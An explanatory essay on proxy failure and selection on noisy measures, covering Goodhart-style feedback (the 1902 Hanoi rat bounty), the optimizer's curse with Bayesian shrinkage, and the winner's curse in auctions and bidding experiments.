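# Proxy failure from one-shot selection on noisy measures

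## What is proxy failure, and where does feedback come into it?

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot easily observe. Exam marks stand in for knowledge, and citation counts for good research. Proxy failure occurs when someone uses a proxy to pursue a goal and the proxy diverges from that goal. Economists call one version of this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

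The term "proxy failure" comes from John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023). *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* brings together about two dozen cases, from monetary policy to birds' plumage, and proposes one feedback mechanism for all of them. In that mechanism, rewarding or selecting on a measure pushes it away from the goal. But a measure can also mislead someone who uses it only once, to choose among options that cannot react to it. Whether that counts as proxy failure without feedback depends on what "feedback" and "failure" mean.

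### A bounty and a shelf of poisons

In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and set out to kill the rats in the city's new sewers. They first hired Vietnamese exterminators, according to the historian Michael Vann, who found the daily kill totals in a French archive and described them on Freakonomics. The totals reached 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June, with no sign that the supply was running out. So the officials offered the public a bounty of one cent per tail, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. They asked for tails because nobody wanted thousands of dead rats at city hall, Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*.

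People turned in thousands of tails. After about three months, officials discovered rats without tails running around just outside the city. They found farms in suburban villages where people bred rats for the bounty, and later a black market that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

Accounts differ on how the story ends. John and colleagues write that the rat population surged when the programme stopped, because people set their now worthless rats free. Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that people cut off the rats' tails and released them to breed while the bounty was still running. On Freakonomics, the release at the end is part of a story about cobras in colonial Delhi. The scheme backfired in both Hanoi accounts. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious to be spending money on something that was "actually increasing the number of rats in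 Hanoi".

Now suppose that the same officials had bought poison instead. A clerk tests twelve tins from twelve makers, trying a spoonful of each on a cage of ten rats, and orders a year's supply of whichever tin killed the most. The makers don't know about the trial, the poison can't change in response to it, and the trial won't be repeated. But one cage may have held old or sickly rats, which would make the poison tried on it look stronger than it is. Choosing the tin with the most deaths favors tins that had this kind of luck.

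In Hanoi the measure got worse over weeks because people changed what they did. A tail handed in on the first morning probably did come from a dead rat. When the clerk chooses a tin of poison, the error is already there and doesn't grow afterwards. John and colleagues note that many writers think the pressure on a measure rises with what people stand to gain from it, and a bounty of two cents a tail would presumably have led to more rat farms. A bigger order for poison, though, would not change what is in any tin. The error there depends on how many tins the clerk tries and how much luck enters each trial.

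### Regulator, goal, agent, proxy

John and colleagues describe all their cases with four terms. A regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by influencing others through some form of feedback. The goal is the state the regulator seeks to bring about. An agent is whatever the regulator rewards, punishes or selects. The proxy is something each agent produces or displays that the regulator uses as a stand-in for the goal. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator and a smaller rat population was the goal. The people bringing in rats were the agents, and the count of tails was the proxy.

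The terms are meant to apply broadly. A market can be a regulator, and so can a population of peahens choosing mates. In that case the peacocks are the agents, and their plumage is the proxy for the quality of the offspring. None of this requires awareness. An agent need not even be "active in any sense", but it must have more than one way of producing or expressing the proxy, and the regulator's feedback must be able to influence those ways. The feedback requirement is easy to overlook, and it matters for the tins.

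John and colleagues give three reasons for using a proxy instead of looking directly at the goal. First, many goals are hard to observe. Hanoi could not run a continuous census of its rats, and a census would not have told the officials whom to pay. Second, nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, so even a well-made measure will miss some. Third, a regulator that must consistently pick the better of any two options has to rank all the options, which in practice means giving each a single number. The clerk buying poison is in this position, because many things can make a poison good but the clerk can order only one tin.

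### The two conditions

According to John and colleagues, a pressure towards proxy failure arises "whenever two conditions are met".

The feedback condition requires regulatory feedback that depends on the proxy and has consequences for the agents. The regulator rewards or selects agents by their proxy, and the proxy rises as a result, "either through agent behaviour or through passive evolutionary dynamics".

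The complexity condition is that many causal paths lead to the proxy and are partly independent of the goal, or the other way round. A diagram in the article sorts the causes into three kinds, which the Hanoi case can illustrate:

- c1 causes serve the goal and leave the proxy alone. Starving the rats out of the sewers would have reduced their number without producing a single tail.
- c2 causes serve both. Someone kills a sewer rat and hands in its tail.
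- c3 causes raise the proxy and do nothing for the goal. Someone cuts the tail off a live rat and lets it go.

The regulator rewards the proxy in the hope of getting more of c2. But c3 earns the same reward and is often easier for the agent, so the agent's effort shifts toward c3, possibly at the expense of c1. John and colleagues add that the Hanoi case was worse than the diagram can show, because breeding rats harmed the goal directly as well as diverting effort from it.

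They justify the complexity condition by arguing that the more ways there are to raise the proxy, the less likely it is that the best of them is also the best way to serve the goal, and the harder it is for a regulator to foresee every shortcut. They call this a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing. They also extend it to agents that do nothing, arguing that a system that samples possibilities at random will "sooner or later" find those that raise the proxy most efficiently, whatever their effect on the goal. A clerk working along a shelf of tins is also sampling possibilities, but it is unclear whether a dozen tins are enough for the argument to apply.

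John and colleagues use "failure" to mean only that the proxy diverges from the goal, not that it becomes worthless. They hold that it diverges when nothing in the system counterbalances the pressure on it. Several things can counterbalance that pressure. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal causally that nobody can fake them. Others inflate, as school grades do, but may still put people in roughly the right order. Some regulators can tolerate a noisier measure. Oliver Braganza, one of the four authors, gives the example of competition in a University of Bonn interview about the article, *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). He says competition limits the divergence because a firm whose internal targets led it to make unusable products would not survive in the market, and its managers know this.

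### Sufficient, or also necessary?

The claim has two steps. If there is feedback on the proxy and the system is complex enough, there is pressure. If there is pressure and nothing holds it back, there is failure. Both steps give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, so "whenever two conditions are met" leaves room for pressure or failure with other causes.

To refute the claim that feedback is sufficient, a critic needs a complex system with feedback on a proxy but no pressure. Such a case is hard to establish because, when a proxy holds up, something may be restraining the pressure. To refute the claim that feedback is necessary, the critic needs a case of proxy failure without feedback. The shelf of poisons can only be evidence against necessity, so it does not count against the sentence with "whenever", which claims sufficiency.

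Many readers nonetheless think proxy failure requires feedback, and the text gives them good grounds. According to the abstract, the paper will identify "central prerequisites" of proxy failure, and a prerequisite is by definition necessary. The feedback condition also states that agents "must be rewarded or selected based on the proxy".

For John and colleagues, the core of proxy failure is the optimization of an imperfect proxy, and optimization means that "some regulatory feedback mechanism promotes the increase of the proxy". Without feedback, then, there is no optimization and no proxy failure in their sense. They also define a regulator as something that gives feedback and an agent as something that receives it, so a case without feedback has neither. The claim that proxy failure requires feedback is therefore true by definition, and no observation could count against it.

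One passage in John and colleagues suggests that feedback speeds up a divergence between proxy and goal that could also occur without it. They argue that a proxy can reflect only the finite set of circumstances in which it formed, while the circumstances it may meet later are unlimited. They conclude that "even random change in a complex environment" should tend to make proxy and goal diverge, and that optimizing the proxy steers the system towards circumstances where this happens. The fairest reading is probably that they claim feedback is sufficient for proxy failure, that their definitions implicitly make it necessary, and that they did not set out to settle the question.

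### Two senses of feedback

"Feedback" has a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, as in "regulatory feedback", it is any consequence for an agent that depends on the agent's score. John and colleagues list reward, ranking, selection and breeding opportunity as forms of it. In the narrow sense, better called a "feedback loop", the result of one round changes the options, the agents or the measure in the next. Both occurred in Hanoi, where officials paid for each rat tail and the payments changed what people brought in the following week.

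The clerk's choice of a tin is regulatory feedback in the broad sense, because the clerk uses the scores to select one tin and pass over the other eleven. It is not a feedback loop, because there is no next round.

Arash Sadri and Sepideh Paknezhad use the wide sense in a commentary published with the article by John and colleagues. They apply the scheme to drug discovery, where researchers pick candidate molecules by how strongly they bind to a target protein. The researchers are the regulators, and the regulatory feedback, they write, is the picking and improving of molecules by binding strength. A molecule cannot respond to a test. But this is not a pure case of selection without a loop, because chemists alter promising molecules and test them again. The worsening they describe also took place among the researchers, who came to rely on binding strength so heavily that it displaced observation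 of what a drug does to the body. Sadri and Paknezhad suspect that other fields with the same habit may need a more general account of where the pressure comes from.

Braganza's explanation of why artificial intelligence is prone to proxy failure is closer to one-shot selection, since it doesn't require a second round. In the University of Bonn interview, he says that designers write a function that gives every option a value, that "the option with the best value is then chosen or used", and that the function is only ever a proxy for what people want.

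Other parts of the text fit only the narrow sense. The regulator's feedback is supposed to influence "the agents' behaviour or properties", and choosing a tin influences neither. Where the agents are passive, as with peacocks, selection changes the next generation, so each generation counts as a round. A pressure that "tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal" also sounds like it acts over time.

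If feedback includes any selection by score, the claim that proxy failure needs feedback is safe but rather trivial, because using a proxy to choose something already counts as feedback. If feedback means a loop, the claim is substantive, and the shelf of poisons could be a counterexample, provided that what goes wrong there counts as failure. The second appendix to the article by John and colleagues and their reply to commentators both bear on which sense they need.

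### A minimal model and four yardsticks

The simplest model of the clerk's problem gives each option a true value V, which is what the chooser wants more of, and a score U, which is what the chooser sees. The difference between them is noise, X:

U = V + X

For a tin of poison, V is how well it kills rats in general, and X is the luck in which rats it was tested on. In the model, X is independent of V, so strong and weak poisons are equally likely to be tested on sickly rats. A real count of dead rats breaks this assumption a little, since a poison that always kills all ten can't score any higher through luck. One-shot selection means scoring a fixed set of n options once and taking the one with the highest U. Selection gets stronger as n grows.

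In terms of the diagram, whatever raises V is a c2 cause, because it raises both the true value and the score. Whatever raises X is a c3 cause, because it raises the score without raising the true value. There are no c1 causes, which would raise the true value without raising the score, because every improvement in a poison shows up in full in its score. The model also has only one round, and nobody in it responds.

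The phrase "divergence of the proxy from the goal" is too loose to describe one-shot selection on a noisy measure, because such a selection can go wrong in several ways.

Disappointment is the chosen option's score minus its true value. In this model, that difference is the noise in the score. For example, if a traveller books the hotel with the highest rating in town, 9.6, and has a stay worth 8.5, the disappointment is 1.1, but the hotel may still be the best in town.

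Shortfall is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. For example, a school might give its mathematics prize to the pupil with the top mark in one examination, when a better mathematician scored lower after sleeping badly. The winner may still be as good as the mark suggests, so there can be a shortfall without disappointment.

Decline is a fall in the expected true value of the chosen option as selection gets stronger. For example, suppose a tenant picks the flat with the most floor space for its advertised rent. Among ten advertisements, that flat is probably a real bargain. Among ten thousand, it is probably one whose rent was printed with a zero missing, so the tenant who searches more advertisements gets a worse deal on average.

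Harm means that the chosen option is worse, on average, than one picked at random. For example, a family that wants a quiet week in the country might look for a cottage with a low rent, taking this as a sign that the village is off the tourist track. If the cheapest cottages on the list are mostly cheap because they back onto a motorway, the family would do better to pick one at random.

The tenant has suffered a decline but no harm. Misprints are as likely in advertisements for good flats as for bad ones, so a flat with a misprint in its advertisement is on average as good as one picked at random. The family does worse than chance because the motorway that moves a cottage up their list also spoils their week.

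## Why does the option with the highest estimate disappoint?

Suppose each of the twelve poisons on the clerk's shelf kills a rat half the time. If the clerk tests each poison on a cage of ten rats, an average of five rats will die per cage. But the clerk chooses the poison from the cage with the most deaths, where about seven and a half rats will die on average. A clerk who relies on that count will expect the poison to kill three quarters of the rats in Hanoi's sewers, but it will kill only half.

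Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it is general. They write about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of each course of action a client could take and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They define an option's true value as the figure the analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A client might pay $50,000 for a study when finding the true value would cost millions. Noise is the difference between the study's estimate and the true value, whether it comes from an unlucky sample, a poor assumption or an arithmetic mistake.

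Smith and Winkler assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that if the analysts could repeat their study of any one option many times, the errors would average out to zero. A client who chooses the option with the highest estimate should still expect disappointment because of the selection, "not because of any inherent bias in the estimates themselves."

### Three worthless options

Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so the client expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The gap grows in proportion to the standard deviation. If the options were all worth 50 and the estimates had a standard deviation of 10, the client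 would expect 58.5 on average and get 50.

With two worthless options the average disappointment is 0.56, with four it is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. Each further option adds less than the one before. With thirty options the average is only about 2, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Smith and Winkler call equal true values the worst possible case, because even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. In terms of shortfall, though, it is the best possible case, since the client cannot choose wrongly. To see what happens when the choice matters, they give the three options true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and leave the noise as it was. Their article understated the disappointment in this example, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures, some of which appear here:

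| Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment, corrected | Disappointment, as first published | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation. The old figures match the winning estimate minus the value of the best option, but the correct calculation subtracts the value of the chosen option. The difference between the old and new figures is therefore the average shortfall, shown in the last column.

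Disappointment falls steadily as the options' true values move apart, because the client picks the best option more often, and an option that is always picked has an unbiased estimate. Shortfall first rises and then falls, because a wrong choice loses little when the options are nearly alike and is rare when they are far apart.

Errors that all the options share cause less disappointment. Smith and Winkler give the example of rival plans for developing an oil field, which may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. If the guess is too high, every plan looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others. They also work through a case with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time, and the client picks it. If the errors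 always coincide, that happens only 50% of the time, and the average disappointment is zero.

### The proof

Ben-Haim sets out a proof that takes only a few lines. Call the option with the highest score w, for winner, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. They may be the same option. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's score, or it would not have won:

U(w) ≥ U(b)

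And the best option's true value is at least as high as the winner's, or it would not be the best:

V(b) ≥ V(w)

Together these give

U(w) − V(w) ≥ U(b) − V(b)

The left side is the disappointment. If the true values are fixed and we average over the noise, the right side averages to zero, because b is the same option every time and its score is unbiased. So the left side averages to at least zero, and to more than zero whenever some other option has a chance of outscoring the best one.

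Each option's score is unbiased, but this does not carry over to the score of the winner, w, because luck affects which option wins.

The proof does not require bell curves, independent errors or equally noisy scores. Disappointment is the sum of the winner's lead in score over the best option, U(w) − U(b); the shortfall, V(b) − V(w); and the best option's own error, U(b) − V(b), which averages to zero when scores are unbiased. The lead is never negative, so with unbiased scores the average disappointment is at least as large as the average shortfall. A school with unbiased marks can give its prize to the wrong pupil one year without overrating that pupil, but it can't keep doing so year after year.

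### Ten options and a hundred

Real options usually differ in value, and a chooser rarely knows by how much. In the model U = V + X, suppose that the true value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Options then differ about as much in true value as in error.

The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winner's score averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. Since value and noise have the same variance, each accounts on average for half of any score. The winner is therefore worth 1.09, and the other 1.09 is luck. Meanwhile the best of the ten options is worth 1.54. The same steps give the figures for a hundred options, with small discrepancies from rounding:

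| Options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best option's true value | Disappointment | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 |

Disappointment and shortfall both grow with the number of options, but so does the true value of the chosen option. It is 1.09 when the chooser looks at ten options and 1.77 when the chooser looks at a hundred, while an option picked at random is worth 0. However long the list, the winner is worth about 71% of what the best option on it is worth. That share is the correlation between score and true value, and it falls as scores get noisier.

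So a chooser in this model is right to take the top option, and to look at more options if doing so takes little effort. The only mistake is to take the score for the option's true value. Calling this proxy failure can only mean that the score overstated the value or that a better option was on the list, because stronger selection on the proxy did bring more of the goal. That gain depends on the shape of the noise, and heavy-tailed noise can prevent it.

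### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each score with a prior, which is a statement of how the chooser thought true values were distributed before seeing any scores. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the proportions. For normal distributions the revised estimate is

m + α(U − m), where α = var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

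Here m is the prior mean, the value of an average option. The weight α is close to 1 when scores are precise and close to 0 when they are mostly noise. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the average. In the worked example m is 0 and α is one half, so the winner's score of 2.18 shrinks to 1.09, its average true value.

This correction works even though the chooser still picks the highest number on a list. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's post quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation, which they call "proper conditioning". The raw scores are right on average for given true values, but a chooser knows only the scores and so needs an estimate that is right on average for given scores. The revised estimate is constructed to meet that requirement. Choosing adds no further error, because the choice depends only on the scores and the estimate already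 accounts for them. For the same reason, the formula does not contain n, the number of options. A chooser with a hundred options shrinks each score by the same proportion as one with ten, and the top score loses more only because it started higher.

If all the scores are equally noisy and all the options share a prior, shrinkage moves every score towards the same mean in the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. The chooser takes the same option as before and still gets 1.09 from it, while the best of the ten is worth 1.54. Shrinkage therefore removes the disappointment but doesn't reduce the shortfall. Reducing the shortfall takes better measurements. Testing each of the ten options four times and averaging the results, for example, would cut it from 0.45 to 0.16. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, also treats regret (a common name for shortfall) and the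 overestimation of winners as separate problems, and concludes that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

### When some scores are noisier than others

Shrinkage can change which option is chosen when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, a farmer might be choosing between two new varieties of wheat. New varieties yield 5 tonnes per hectare on average, and their true yields have a standard deviation of 0.5 tonnes per hectare. The error in measuring a variety's yield from a single test plot has a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hectare.

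The seed company tried variety A on sixteen plots, where it averaged 5.8 tonnes. Averaging over sixteen plots divides the standard deviation of the error by four, to 0.25. It tried variety B on one plot, where it yielded 6.5 tonnes. On the raw scores B wins easily. The weights are

A: α = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8
B: α = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2

so the revised estimates are 5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 5.64 tonnes for A and 5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 5.3 tonnes for B. The farmer should plant A. Here the correction improves the expected harvest as well as the forecast of it.

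*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, simulated the same problem with charities. Fifteen "grounded" charities had noise half as large as the real differences between charities, and fifteen "speculative" ones had noise four times as large as those differences. The two groups were equally good on average. A donor who took the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time. A donor who considered only the grounded charities and took the highest estimate among them saved nearly twice as many lives as the first donor. A donor who used shrinkage chose a grounded charity 90% of the time and did better than both. Adding the speculative charities therefore made the first donor's choice much worse, even though the noise was normally distributed. The earlier example showed no decline only because every option was equally noisy.

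A choice between a familiar option and a new one is an extreme case of unequal noise. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) considers a boss whose current policy is known to earn 100. New policies earn 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors in the staff's estimates have the same standard deviation. A new policy is then worth adopting only if its estimate is at least 110, because an estimate of 110 shrinks to 100 once the boss allows for the error. The boss is therefore right to turn down a policy with an estimate of 108, although this looks timid to an outsider.

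Hiring can work the same way. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that an employer who hires everyone above a fixed test score takes too many people, and worse ones, from the group whose scores are noisier. Shrinking the scores reverses the effect.

Sometimes the noise grows with the score. A post on the GiveWell blog models very rough estimates of how much good a charity does as having an error as large as the estimate. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of x then shrinks to x / (1 + x²). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.4, and 10 becomes about 0.1, so above 1, a higher estimate is a reason to expect less good from the charity.

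### Where does the prior come from?

Muehlhauser calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". One reader replied that it wasn't obvious which prior to use, and Ben-Haim raises the same problem in lecture notes.

Chris Smith, who used to lead cost-effectiveness work at the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the most forceful case for this objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of how things turned out, but most philanthropy has neither. He argues that treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't solve this, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". He also doesn't think that putting a number on a hunch turns it into a prior. He suggests that if you asked several atheists how likely it is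 that an all-powerful god exists, some would say 10% and others 0.001%, and calculations based on those numbers would give very different results.

The guarantee against disappointment depends on the prior being right. Suppose ten options are all worthless, but the client believes their values vary as much as the noise does. The client shrinks the top score from 1.54 to 0.77 and still gets nothing, so half of the disappointment remains. A client who shrinks the scores too much will be pleasantly surprised, but may also pass over a better option if some scores are noisier than others.

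The data can sometimes supply the prior. The variance of the scores is the sum of the variance of the true values and the variance of the noise. A company that runs thousands of experiments can observe the variance of the scores and work out the variance of the noise from the number of people in each experiment. Subtracting the second from the first gives the variance of the true values. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) use a method of this kind at Meta, which tests product changes on random groups of users and launches the ones that do well. They add a shrinkage factor specific to each experiment to protect against a poor prior, and report less bias than with existing methods even when their assumptions are badly wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) conceded that Bayesian analysis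 may be especially sensitive to the prior when people select on the results.

The clerk in Hanoi could do a crude version of this after a single trial. If every poison kills half the time, chance alone gives the death counts a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the standard deviation of the twelve counts is no larger than that, the clerk has no reason to think any poison is better than the rest, and might as well buy the cheapest.

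Rasmusen suggests that managers can also find the right bar for new policies by trial and error, raising it until the policies they adopt stop disappointing, without thinking about priors. This takes many rounds, so it doesn't help someone who chooses only once. That person can instead test the winner again. The new result will be unbiased because its error did not affect which option won.

GiveWell often can't do either, since it rarely learns what a programme achieved. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) describes a more informal approach, in which researchers use their judgement to adjust individual inputs. One trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their income as adults by 10% a year. GiveWell cuts that effect by 87%, because nobody has replicated it and it seems implausibly large given how little the treatment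 changed things like years of schooling. It makes little or no adjustment to the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine, which comes from several consistent trials. GiveWell adjusts inputs rather than the final estimate because it thinks people have better intuitions about the effect of deworming on income than about the cost-effectiveness of a whole programme. It says it doesn't know whether the adjustments bring it closer to the truth.

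titotal suspects that GiveWell is still too generous to uncertain programmes, because it examines each one in isolation and ignores its own selection among them. If the adjusted figures really are what GiveWell should believe given the evidence, this worry is misplaced, for the same reason that n doesn't appear in the formula. But if the adjustments are too small for the noisier programmes, those programmes will tend to rise to the top. Without true values to compare against, it is hard to tell which is the case.

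Chris Smith's objection matters most when some options' estimates are much noisier than others. If the noise is about equal, someone without a prior can still choose the option with the top score, but won't know how much to expect from it. If the noise varies a lot, as between a charity with twenty trials behind it and one with a persuasive argument, the choice itself depends on numbers that may be little more than guesses.

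### Before the curse had a name

Writers on corporate finance noticed the effect decades before Smith and Winkler. K. C. Brown published a note in 1974 on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects. Brown and later Seymour Smidt argued, in Rasmusen's summary, that the estimates for adopted projects look too optimistic because companies reject projects with low estimates. J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about "postdecision surprises" in 1984, and Smith and Winkler adopted their term for the difference between what a decision delivers and what the chooser expected.

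People who encounter the effect at work tend to attribute it to other causes. In a 1987 survey cited by Rasmusen, 80% of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies said that revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high. About 37% thought this was intentional, and 36% blamed inexperience. Both explanations may well have been right in some cases, but projects would also have disappointed with honest and competent forecasters, provided that companies picked the ones with the highest forecasts. A disappointing result is therefore weak evidence that anyone gamed the measure.

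In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) recalls that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu came upon the same problem independently and published a paper about it in 2007, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". They studied many choices between two options, whereas Smith and Winkler had studied one choice among many. Suppose a clinic sees a thousand kinds of patient and has two treatments for each. For every kind, it picks the treatment with the better estimated result, then averages the winning estimates to predict how well its patients will do. If the two treatments are always equally good and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the prediction will be too high by about 0.56. Averaging over a thousand choices doesn't remove this error, because the winning estimate is too high on average for every kind of patient.

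Gelman adds that the curse is that a naive estimate of the result will be too optimistic, "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions". This holds for the clinic if it knows each treatment about equally well. If one treatment in each pair is new and has been tested only in a small trial, the clinic will choose it too often, and its patients will do worse than they could have.

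## How does the winner's curse turn estimation error into a loss?

The oil company Arco once won every drilling lease it bid on at a sale. Paying for them strained its budget for a couple of years, according to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* in AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. Three Arco engineers, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, had to make sure it didn't happen again. They published their explanation in 1971 and called the problem the winner's curse.

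The engineers argued that a company tends to win the leases it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Even if its estimates are right on average across all the leases it bids on, they will be too high on average for the leases it wins. The engineers thought this was true of any auction for something of uncertain value, and *On Competitive Bidding* (Oren and Williams, 1975) supported this with a mathematical model.

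### Five companies and one lease

In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows its value, and each bidder estimates it with some error. An oil lease comes close, because the oil is worth about the same to whoever pumps it. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, contrast an oil lease with an oil painting, which one bidder may want to resell and another may simply like.

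Suppose a lease is worth $100 million and five companies estimate its value. Their estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Each company submits its estimate as a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. The highest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.16, so the winning bid averages 100 + 1.16 × 20 = 123 million dollars, and the winner loses $23 million on average.

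In the model U = V + X, V is 100 for every bidder, so only the noise X decides who wins, and there is no shortfall.

The winner's curse differs from the optimizer's curse in that the estimate sets the price. Smith and Winkler's disappointed client was no poorer for having been too hopeful. But a company that wins by bidding its estimate overpays the seller by however much the estimate exceeds the lease's value. The lease is worth the same however many companies bid, yet the average loss rises from 23 with five bidders to 31 with ten and 37 with twenty.

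### Bidding as though you had already won

To avoid the loss, a company has to work out what the lease would probably be worth if it won. The economist Richard Thaler told Michigan Public (2025) that a bidder should ask, "if I win the auction, will I be happy?" Suppose a company knew nothing about the lease's value beforehand and estimates it at 126. The highest of five estimates is 23 too high on average, so if 126 is the highest, the lease is probably worth about 103. If all five companies take 23 off their estimates, the winner will break even on average. Ten companies would each have to take off 31.

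The number of rivals matters in a common-value auction because all the estimates are of the same lease and each bidder sees only its own. A bidder that wins can infer that the other estimates were probably lower, and nineteen lower estimates are stronger evidence than four that its own is too high. The number of options didn't appear in the formula for shrinkage because Smith and Winkler's client sees every score, and each score is for a different option. A low estimate for one oil field isn't evidence about the value of another, unless the estimates share errors.

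A company that only breaks even has no reason to bid, so in practice it should take off more. Kagel and Levin work this out for the auctions in their experiments, where each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance ε of the true value. On average, n estimates divide that range, which is 2ε wide, into n + 1 equal gaps. The highest estimate is therefore one gap below the top of the range, which puts it above the true value by

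ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

If ε is $12, this comes to $7.20 with four bidders and $9 with seven, which is how much bidders must take off their estimates to break even on average. In equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing only its own bid, they take off nearly the whole $12. The winner then makes an average profit of $4.80 with four bidders and $3 with seven. The equilibrium bid is about the same in both cases, but there is less room for error with seven. If everyone takes off $8, the winner makes money on average with four bidders but loses money with seven.

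The Decision Lab's *Winner's Curse* lists the simpler rules that Capen, Clapp and Campbell gave oil companies. A company should bid lower when it knows less than its rivals, when it is less sure of its estimate, and when there are more than three bidders. But Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003) point out in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* that fear of the curse can keep companies from bidding at all, so a lease worth drilling may go unsold.

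### Jars of coins

Many economists doubted that oil companies would keep overbidding. Kagel and Levin write that some suspected the companies of warning about overbidding to get their rivals to bid less. Company records were inconclusive. Early offshore leases that attracted seven or more bidders lost money on average, as the winner's curse would predict. But most leases attracted fewer than six bids, so the companies may have corrected for the usual number of rivals and bid too much when more turned up.

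Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested the idea on 419 business students in twelve classes at Boston University. Each class bid on four items, including a jar of 800 pennies and a pile of 400 small paper clips that the experimenters said were worth two cents each. Unknown to the students, each item was worth $8. The students were told that they were competing against a group of between 4 and 26 people, and for each item they wrote down an estimate of its value and a sealed bid. The highest bidder would pay the bid and receive the item's value in cash, and the closest estimate would win $2.

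The students' estimates averaged $5.13, below the true value of $8, and most students bid well below their own estimates. Both should have protected them from overpaying. Even so, the winning bid averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01. A few very high bids account for some of that loss, but the winning bid was over $8 in 26 of the 48 auctions.

Greater uncertainty and more rivals make the curse worse, but the students barely adjusted for either. They lowered their bids by only three cents for every extra dollar of uncertainty about the value. The number of rivals had no significant effect on their bids, but each additional rival raised the average winning bid by about 18 cents.

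### What repeated play did to the losses

Bazerman and Samuelson gave the students no results until the experiment was over, so perhaps the students were just making beginners' mistakes. Kagel, Levin and their colleagues let bidders learn over a series of auctions. After each one, everybody saw all the bids and estimates, the true value, and the winner's profit or loss. The bidders started with some cash, and anyone who ran out had to stop.

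Beginners still did badly. Over the first nine auctions, winners lost an average of $2.57, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. The winner made money in only 17% of the auctions, and 40% of the bidders went bankrupt. Professional bidders from the construction industry also suffered from the winner's curse in a similar experiment, in which the lowest offer won.

One objection was that people with little cash left had little to lose, so it made sense for them to gamble. Another team, Lind and Plott, therefore had people agree to work off any debts by photocopying and running errands. The results were largely the same.

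People who had been in at least one earlier experiment did better. In groups of three or four, they made $4.32 per auction, against an equilibrium prediction of $7.48, but in groups of six or seven, the same people lost $0.54 per auction. They had learned roughly how far below their estimates to bid in a small group, but they bid higher in larger groups when they should have bid slightly lower. Kagel and Levin conclude that they had learned a habit that suited one situation without understanding the reason for it. With more practice, bidders rarely bid above the break-even level, though their profits stayed well below the equilibrium prediction.

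The estimates were as noisy in the last auction as in the first, but feedback reduced the losses because bidders learned to bid further below their estimates. The rules may also have helped, because the people who overbid the most tended to go bankrupt and drop out.

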